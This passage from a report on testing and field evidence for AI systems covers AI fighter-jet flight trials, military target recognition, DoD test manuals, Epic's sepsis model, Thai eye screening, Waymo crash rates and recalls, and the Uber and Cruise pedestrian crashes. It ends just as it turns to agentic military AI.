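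The researchers also found differences between the simulator and the flights. They had trained the controller on data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in earlier flights it had arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. The simulation also stopped at interception. In the air, the interceptor flew through the virtual target and then turned sharply to find it again, which the training had never included. They suspected that the estimate of the target's position was poor on one flight, but could not confirm it because they had not recorded the estimate.

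The flights included six engagements with a stationary virtual target and eight with a moving one. Even if all 14 were independent and successful, they would show only that the controller fails less than about 19% of the time, not that vision and control work together.

### AI pilots in fighter aircraft

The X-62A flights followed the same path from simulator to aircraft on a larger scale. They were part of Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme whose agents (programs that choose their own actions) had first fought simulated dogfights. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded their agents into the aircraft in early December 2022 and made multiple flights over several days. The programme manager told Breaking Defense (2023) that there had been no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".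 An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that flying the agents to check such differences was critical, and that the team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours.

*Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that the team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. A release from Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, gives the same figures. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose encounters, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

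Pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but did not have to during the dogfights. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have met in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a pilot very little time to react. The aircraft also had automatic safety trips. Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that these protected the aircraft very well and that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

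The published results mostly concern whether agents could control the aircraft while obeying safety limits and combat training rules. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who had won the dogfights. A few months earlier, after a briefing on DARPA's comparisons of manned and unmanned fighters, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". That qualification matters because, according to DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, the agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations instead of live sensors. Knowing exactly where the enemy is makes a pilot's job much easier than having to work it out from a radar. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the aircraft's trials did not cover contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

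The team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight, so its 21 flights did not test one unchanged system. If they had, and if the flights were independent and free of failures, testers could be 95% confident that the system fails on fewer than about 13% of such flights. If the last version flew only once, testers could say with the same confidence only that it fails on fewer than 95% of them. The flights are better evidence for the test method, since the team repeatedly revised an experimental system and flew it again without an accident.

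The dogfighting trials continued in 2024. In May, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in September 2024 a safety filter that adjusts a human pilot's commands passed all 14 of its test points on the same aircraft.

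Lockheed Martin has since used the X-62A to test an AI system for evading missiles. The Aviationist (2026) describes how its engineers moved from their own simulation to an F-16 simulator and then to live flight, while adjusting the simulation to match the aircraft's real behaviour. Lockheed says this made the engineers confident that the updates they sent to the aircraft would work. A good fit to past flights is not enough to justify that confidence, because engineers can tune a simulator until it reproduces any flight they have already seen. They should record the simulator's prediction before the next flight and then compare it with what happens.

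### The F-16 and Rafale trials of 2026

On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM, a joint programme with the Air Force that adds AI control to standard F-16s without changing their core software. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that pilots first flew the modified F-16s in June to check that the aircraft worked properly, and that agents took control in July. On the first flight with an agent in control, according to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took over again for the landing. The pilot can switch between human and AI control at any time.

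These agents will have to use the F-16's own sensors and communications. Valpiani told Aerospace America that they will fly under the same conditions as human pilots in training. This makes the trials more realistic, but failures will be harder to explain, because an agent may now lose a fight either by making a poor decision or by misjudging where the other aircraft is. The testers will need to record both the agent's decisions and its estimates of the other aircraft's position.

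The plan follows the same progression as a new pilot's training. Agents will start with dogfights and one-against-one fights at growing distances, then fly in pairs, and finally in teams of four against four. Later they will face electronic warfare and simulated missiles. Human pilots may need one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four fights. Success at one stage is only limited evidence of success at the next, because an agent that flies well alone has not had to share targets with a wingman or keep out of the wingman's way.

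DARPA's announcement included no performance results. Valpiani said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far pilots can trust it. For now, the public evidence shows that the switch, the modified aircraft and at least one agent worked together in flight.

Even less is public about the Rafale, a French fighter. On 22 September 2026, Dassault Aviation (2026) announced that it had tested two new algorithms in flight, one from its own engineers and one developed with Thales/cortAIx. The company wants supervised cockpit AI that serves the crew, and says both functions are mature enough for future versions of the aircraft. Satam (2026), in *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support*, notes that Dassault did not disclose what the algorithms do or how it set up the tests. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the algorithms flew the aircraft.

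Satam also writes that the company now has the operational data it needs. The French press release only lists the availability and quality of such data, real or simulated, among the problems that military AI developers have to master. An outsider who doesn't know the functions cannot say what would count as a failure. For example, if an algorithm suggests which threat to deal with first, the important results would be how often the crew follow a bad suggestion and how often they ignore a good one.

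### Drops in recognition accuracy

Trials sometimes reveal much lower accuracy than developers expected. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program. As reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile, but its performance collapsed after a subtle change.

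After the change, the program was right 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried about its confidence. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes him saying it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". A well-calibrated model is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. An analyst who trusted this program's confidence would expect about 10 errors in 100 targets and get 75. A monitor that flagged targets for human review only when confidence was low would miss most of those errors.

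Simpson blamed the failure on training with the wrong data. Better data would probably have helped, but militaries often have many images of one kind, such as overhead views from drones, and few of other kinds. A user in a new location also has to discover that the training data are wrong before anyone can replace them, and the program's confidence did not indicate that they were.

A small local test would have revealed the problem. Suppose the user labels 20 independent images from the new sensor. A program that is right 90% of the time gets about 18 right, and has less than one chance in 100,000 of getting ten or fewer. A program that is right 25% of the time gets about five right, and has about a 0.4% chance of getting more than ten. Twenty images are enough to detect a drop this large, though too few to establish a failure rate of one in 5,000.

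Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in military images. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of figures Bloomberg reported in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The summary includes no figure for soldiers in snow, who presumably do worse there too, so the size of the gap in winter is unclear. The figures may also be too old to describe the models Maven uses now.

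Lower accuracy does not necessarily make Maven less useful to a commander. Suppose 100 tanks are spread evenly over 10,000 images, and the percentages are recall. Soldiers who have time to study 2,000 images will find about 17 tanks. A model that processes all the images will find about 60, or 30 in snow. But it will also raise false alarms, and the advantage could disappear if soldiers spend most of their time rejecting them. A fair comparison would measure how many tanks the soldiers correctly identify in the time available, with and without the model. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the 18th Airborne Corps of the US Army's adoption of Maven as a success for cooperation between soldiers and technology companies, which is compatible with a modest recognition score.

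The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes mixed results from more recent Air Force tests that used AI to help with targeting decisions. Hallucinations are invented or unfounded outputs. The article also describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. Even an accurate assistant contributes nothing to the mission if the pilot turns it off, and at least one pilot in those tests did so before the assistant could help.

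### Testing with the people who will use the system

Developmental tests help engineers find and fix problems while they build a system, whereas operational tests try out the whole system with typical users. The US Department of Defense gives guidance on developmental tests in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and on operational and live-fire tests in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024.

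The guidebook states that test teams cannot test many AI components comprehensively. A small change in the input can alter the output, the models have a huge number of parameters, and developers change the models often, so results from one test may not apply more widely. The guidebook therefore recommends that testers join a project early, while they can still challenge untestable requirements, such as "detects mines reliably", and influence the concept of employment, the plan for how a unit will use the system.

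The manual requires an evaluation of operational effectiveness and suitability, and of survivability and lethality where they apply. Effectiveness is broadly whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system, and suitability is whether the unit can operate and maintain it in the field. The test strategy should also include accuracy, precision and recall, but testers have to adapt these measures to the mission and evaluate the model as part of the whole system. They must also consider the effects of compressing a model to fit on different hardware, since the original model's test score may not apply to the compressed version.

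The manual distinguishes two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share one set so that everyone measures the model the same way. Testers withhold a second, independent set so that developers cannot tune the model to it. The independent set must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. Testers should report scores for familiar and unfamiliar examples separately, because a combined score depends on the proportion of each. The manual also calls for expanding the set over time, so a change in the score from one year to the next may come from the new images.

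Users are part of the system under test. Among the things to assess, the manual lists how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time, and whether the instructions are good enough. A developer's own engineers would be poor substitutes for ordinary users because they already know the system's weak points. Only a test with ordinary crews could show whether the taxiing aircraft's pilots look for signs less often after a month of correct warnings.

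### Planning the trials

A separate National Academies report on AI testing in the US Air Force concludes that users and operators have as much say as developers and test organisations in how much testing is enough. The National Academies expect users to compare the new system with what they had before. Designed experiments make such comparisons efficient by changing several factors at once in a planned pattern.

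Suppose a mine-clearance unit wants to know how a detector affects the time it takes to clear a practice lane. The unit varies three factors: with or without the detector, daylight or dusk, and bare or grassy ground. Testing each of the eight combinations on two lanes takes 16 lanes. The unit can then estimate each factor's effect by comparing the eight lanes at one setting with the eight at the other. If it instead changed one factor at a time, starting without the detector in daylight on bare ground, it would need four set-ups with eight lanes each, or 32 lanes, for the same precision, and it would never test dusk and grass together.

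If clearance times vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the standard error of each comparison is 10 minutes, so the 16 lanes can reliably reveal only large effects. They are also too few to show that the detector finds every mine in 99% of lanes, which takes about 300 lanes without a miss. The unit needs both the 16-lane comparison and the longer test, and it should use several teams. If one unusually skilled team clears every lane, the results may be a poor guide to how other teams would perform.

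Test organisations decide the scope of testing by assessing the risks to the mission, and the manual does not set a fixed number of trials. The manual suggests measuring whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in operations, much as Kuhn's combinatorial coverage does. For rare or dangerous conditions, it allows simulation, sometimes combined with live equipment, but requires testers to check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment.

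The manual focuses on supervised learning and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. This leaves a large gap, which includes language models that help staff plan operations and systems such as the neural network controller in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, which researchers trained by reinforcement learning to fly a simulated X-62A. The guidebook also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

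The Pentagon's operational test office issued the manual and has to approve exceptions to it for major programmes under its oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. A smaller office can examine fewer test plans in detail, so programmes may have more freedom to judge their own evidence. This risk is greatest for systems outside the manual's scope, because reviewers have no agreed procedure for them.

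### Retesting after an update

The manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. A trigger might be a retrained model, a new sensor or a change in the threat. Testers have to record which versions of the model and data they used, and relate any change in performance to earlier tests.

For a detector, testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same recorded images. Suppose the detector decides whether each of 10,000 images contains a sign, and the versions disagree on 40. The testers need to find the right answer for only those 40, because on the others both versions are right or both are wrong. If the new version is right on 30 and the old one on 10, the update fixes 30 errors and introduces 10, for a net reduction of 20. But if the 10 new errors are all in fog, a user at a foggy airport may be better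 off with the old version.

This shortcut does not work for a pilot or any other system whose actions change its later inputs. Once the new version steers differently, the recorded images no longer show what its camera would have recorded. Testers then have to repeat the trial in a simulator or in the air, and check that the simulator still matches the aircraft in the situations the new version gets into.

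The manual also calls for timely detection of changes in the data during service, and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance deteriorates. An earlier version's test results are relevant again only if conditions have not changed since those tests.

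## Performance and failures recorded after deployment

Once a system is in service, its operators can count its failures over many patients or miles, and investigators can reconstruct how a particular failure happened. This evidence comes from the user's real conditions, so there is no need to argue that a test resembles them, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and notice when one happens.

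### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, the model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own studies. This measure is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

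In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) measured an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, using records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study. A later meta-analysis combined three studies and got 0.65, but chance could explain almost none of the variation between hospitals, so a hospital could not assume that its own figure would be close to 0.65.

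Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but thought its definition was too imprecise to matter to patients because it relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so they learn little from a high score after the order.

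Alerts need to be timely as well as accurate. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model raised an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis (41%). When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window for sepsis, the model's recall was 14.7%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

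### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that replaced a single weighted formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model flagged 60% of the study's sepsis patients before onset.

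| Health system | Area under the curve | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at all four sites, where the original's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score means different things at different sites, so if Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch far fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis patients.

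The 60% does not include the patients in the last column. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out people who developed sepsis in that hour with no blood count. These patients got no usable warning, and counting them as misses lowers the model's recall to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Staff also have to deal with false alarms. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, and hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts, but most of those that remain are false. Correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, which could give them useful time. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

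### How alerts distort their own record

Doctors' responses to alerts affect the data researchers use to judge the model. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and it may then look correct because the patient meets the definition. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

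Successful treatment has the opposite effect, making the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, 20 of them for patients who would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prompted by the alerts prevent it in five. The hospital's records will show 15 correct alerts instead of 20. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it may learn to give low scores to patients like the five whose sepsis was prevented.

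Such changes are one form of drift, a gradual change in a model's performance after deployment. Wong and colleagues write that drift caused by clinicians' behaviour is a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. A falling score could mean that the model is getting worse, the patients have changed or the treatment is working, and the hospital needs other evidence to tell which.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

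Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Google developed a network to detect the damage in photographs of the eye. An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to assess.

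In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a system to detect diabetic retinopathy from eye photographs. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, and the system refused to grade images below its quality standard. Patients whose images were rejected then faced a trip to a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results. None of these problems would lower the network's accuracy on gradable images.

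If the network finds 95% of disease in gradable images but rejects one image in five, it finds 76% of all disease by itself. If half the patients with rejected images then see a specialist, and the specialist misses nothing, the programme finds 86%. Better lighting or a closer specialist could raise that figure more than a better network could.

Observation and interviews can reveal such problems but not how often they occur in other clinics. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, gave 7,651 patients the system's results in real time. The network was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard, so the result does not show what would happen in a clinic without them. About 32% of patients needed a referral, which is a lot of work for 200 specialists. Some of these patients were referred because of ungradable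 images or poor eyesight.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
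| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human crash rate in each district by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. A search team can similarly reweight its detector's test results by condition.

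The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its own vehicles involved in a crash, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate.

People also fail to report many crashes to police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for human injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its cities also have no significant snow, so the results don't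 show how safely its cars drive in snow.

### Which outcomes have enough miles

Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, so the difference is clear for the five areas together. Results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

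Waymo says, in answers published with its figures to March 2026, that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes alone. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. But their figure assumes an unchanged system and the national death rate, while Waymo has changed its software many times and its comparison covers only city streets.

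Waymo defends pooling its software versions because most of the miles are recent and splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Readers can partly check this by subtracting the March totals from the June totals. Over those three months, the cars travelled 50.7 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, compared with roughly 160 expected at the benchmark rate. If Waymo did not revise its earlier counts, that is a reduction of about 83%, close to the overall figure. There were apparently no new crashes with serious injuries, but only about eight were expected at the benchmark rate.

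### An independent count and its critics

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts for much of that time, so the researchers kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. These were 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged.

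Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The researchers judged each crash by hand, which leaves room for error, but even if they had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would be 37% lower than the human one. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

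The study could not give a crash rate for any company except Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Even independent researchers must therefore rely on Waymo's own mileage figures to calculate its crash rate. IIHS's president considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports some critics' view that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average human-driven fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

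Waymo replies that current drivers are the right comparison because it wants to measure the effect of its cars on current traffic. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. The types of crash also suggest that automatic braking alone does not explain Waymo's results. Automatic braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was only 48% for that type, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

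Koopman's objection is harder to answer with crash rates, because it concerns events that the rates don't count.

### Recalls for behaviour that the rates missed

In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because of how they behaved near school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, a car could stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on while the lights were still flashing. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one while a pupil was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

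These school bus violations could be very dangerous and still have no visible effect on the injury rate. If one in 1,000 led to an injury, the 25 recorded violations would cause 0.025 injuries on average, while Waymo had about 180 injury crashes of other kinds. An analyst would need the number of violations per encounter with a school bus, which requires counting the encounters.

The fix may not have worked. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had updated them all (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour significantly and had received no citations since March. Those eight months without citations are limited evidence that the fix worked, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires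 somebody to record the offence.

Closed freeway lanes were a similar problem. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles entered construction zones six times near Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times near San Francisco on one day in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better recognition would fix only the first. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating the software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

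Waymo's driverless cars again entered closed lanes in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report. Waymo restricted where the cars could operate on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed another recall, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

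None of these 11 entries caused a collision or injury. The published crash comparison excludes freeways, so freeway passengers were relying on a safety record from city streets.

A second recall on the same day concerned police directing traffic. In May, a Waymo had correctly stopped for an officer's hand signal. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and once they had gone, it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found no other collision with this cause. By stopping at first, the car would have passed a test of whether it recognises hand signals. To find the fault, testers would have had to hide the officer for a few seconds and check whether the car stayed stopped.

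### The Uber crash in Tempe

Accident investigators can trace a failure through a system moment by moment. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres from her.

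The unexpected input was a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, switched several times between that and an unknown object, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognize that she was crossing in front of the car.

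The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the automation was in control. The human operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact.

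Hard braking, at about 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in 28 metres. Starting to brake at least 1.4 seconds before the impact would therefore have prevented it. Starting 1.2 seconds before would have reduced the car's speed at impact to about 17 miles per hour. These figures ignore the short time brakes need to take full effect.

Testers could have found the fault by having someone walk a bicycle across a closed track at night, with the car's response under safe control, and recording the predicted path as well as the label. Scoring single images would have been less useful, because "bicycle" is an understandable label for some of them. An analyst using STPA could have found the one-second delay without a track test, by asking what happens if a control action comes too late. Braking is an obvious action to check.

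Herzberg's death also shows that designers can fail to anticipate a common input. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, but the designers' requirements left this out. Driving more miles would therefore have helped only if somebody had examined how the software handled these pedestrians in encounters that did not end in a collision.

### The Cruise dragging in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

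According to Cruise's recall filing, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic for safety, which makes sense if another vehicle has hit the car and nobody is beneath it. In this case, the software did not expect a woman to be under the car after another driver had hit her, and moving the car added to her injuries.

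Testers could have staged the collision with a dummy and kept the software running afterwards. A simulator that stopped at impact could not have revealed the problem, just as the interceptor's simulation described earlier stopped before the turn that caused trouble in flight. Designers could also have required the car to stay still after a collision until it had accounted for everyone involved, without having to foresee how a person might end up underneath it.

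Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated that, without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A rate estimated from one event is very imprecise, because the true average frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times as high.

### Connecting causes to rates

A table of crash outcomes counts the Cruise collision as one crash with a serious injury. The entry would be the same if the first impact had caused the injury and the car had then stayed still, so the table cannot show what the car's second movement contributed to the injury. Analysts can use crash records to compare fleets, but engineers cannot tell from the crash rates what to repair.

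Investigators, by contrast, start with a failure and usually do not know how many similar encounters ended safely. The Tempe investigation explains why Uber's car failed to brake, but not how often its software lost track of a pedestrian's path. IIHS found 50 Cruise crashes serious enough for a police report, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

Engineers can estimate how often a known failure will cause an accident by studying precursors, events that can lead to an accident but usually end harmlessly. For example, an accident investigation might find that software sometimes discards a pedestrian's tracked path when it changes the pedestrian's classification. Engineers might then search their driving logs and find 200 cases in a million miles. If simulations suggest that one case in 20,000 would end in a collision, they can expect about one collision in 100 million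 miles. The one-in-20,000 estimate is much less certain than the count of cases, but engineers can improve it before anyone else is hurt.

Waymo's 11 closed-lane entries are also precursors. They gave the company and its regulators a reason to act before a car hit a road worker. Looking for precursors works only when somebody already knows how to recognise the failure in the logs, and people often learn that only from the first accident of its kind.

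### Shadow operation

A user can gather field evidence before relying on a model by running it in shadow mode, logging its outputs without acting on them, and later comparing the log with what happened. For a hospital, this would work as follows:

1. The model scores every patient, without showing the scores to staff.
2. Doctors treat patients as usual.
3. Reviewers establish which patients developed sepsis and when, without looking at the scores.
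4. The hospital works out how many cases the model would have flagged in time and how many false alarms staff would have faced.

A trial that hides the scores from clinicians need not take long. A hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to estimate a recall of about 60% to within five percentage points. At the rates in the 2026 study, Michigan would have that many in about five weeks and MetroHealth in about eleven. Because clinicians don't see the scores, they can't respond to them by placing orders that are later used to define a sepsis case or by giving treatment that prevents one.

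The four health systems did something close to this. When they switched to Epic's new version, they left the original running silently so Wong and colleagues could score both on the same patients. The comparison may slightly favour the new version, since only its alerts could influence doctors. The researchers would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital with no existing alert could more easily run a trial without this bias.

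Shadow operation would also have revealed the rejected photographs in Thailand before any patient had to travel because of one, but it would not have shown how nurses would respond to the results. To learn this, a clinic can let staff see the outputs while specialists still check each case, as the later Thai study did.

In shadow operation, developers run driving software while a person drives and log every moment when the software would have acted differently. For example, a test driver might slow for someone pushing a bicycle when the software would not have braked. Engineers have to review each disagreement because the driver may have made the mistake. The log also cannot show what would have followed from the software's choice, because the sensors recorded only what happened after the driver's actions. Shadow operation could have exposed the misclassification of Herzberg, but probably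 not the Cruise car's error in pulling over after a collision, because a test driver would try to avoid the collision.

After deployment, the operator has to watch for drift. Waymo's cars now travel about 3.9 million miles a week and, at the current crash rate, have about 10 or 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled that rate, an alarm set at 17 crashes in four weeks would catch the change in that period about 84% of the time and go off by chance in about 4% of normal periods. Crashes with serious injuries are about 60 times rarer, so the same check on those alone would take nearly five years at the present mileage. The operator therefore has to look for changes in precursors, such as entries into closed lanes, well before then.

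## Reviews of test practice for systems that act and remember

On 25 June 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. Such agents are usually built around a language model and work towards a goal over many steps. They use tools such as databases, often keep a memory between sessions, and may hand parts of their task to other agents. In the announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

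In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) studied the tests used for agents rather than any particular agent. They conclude that an agent could pass an established test process without giving anyone good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. The underlying models are also hard to evaluate, and in July 2026 leading AI developers disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes.

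### What 240 test practices take for granted

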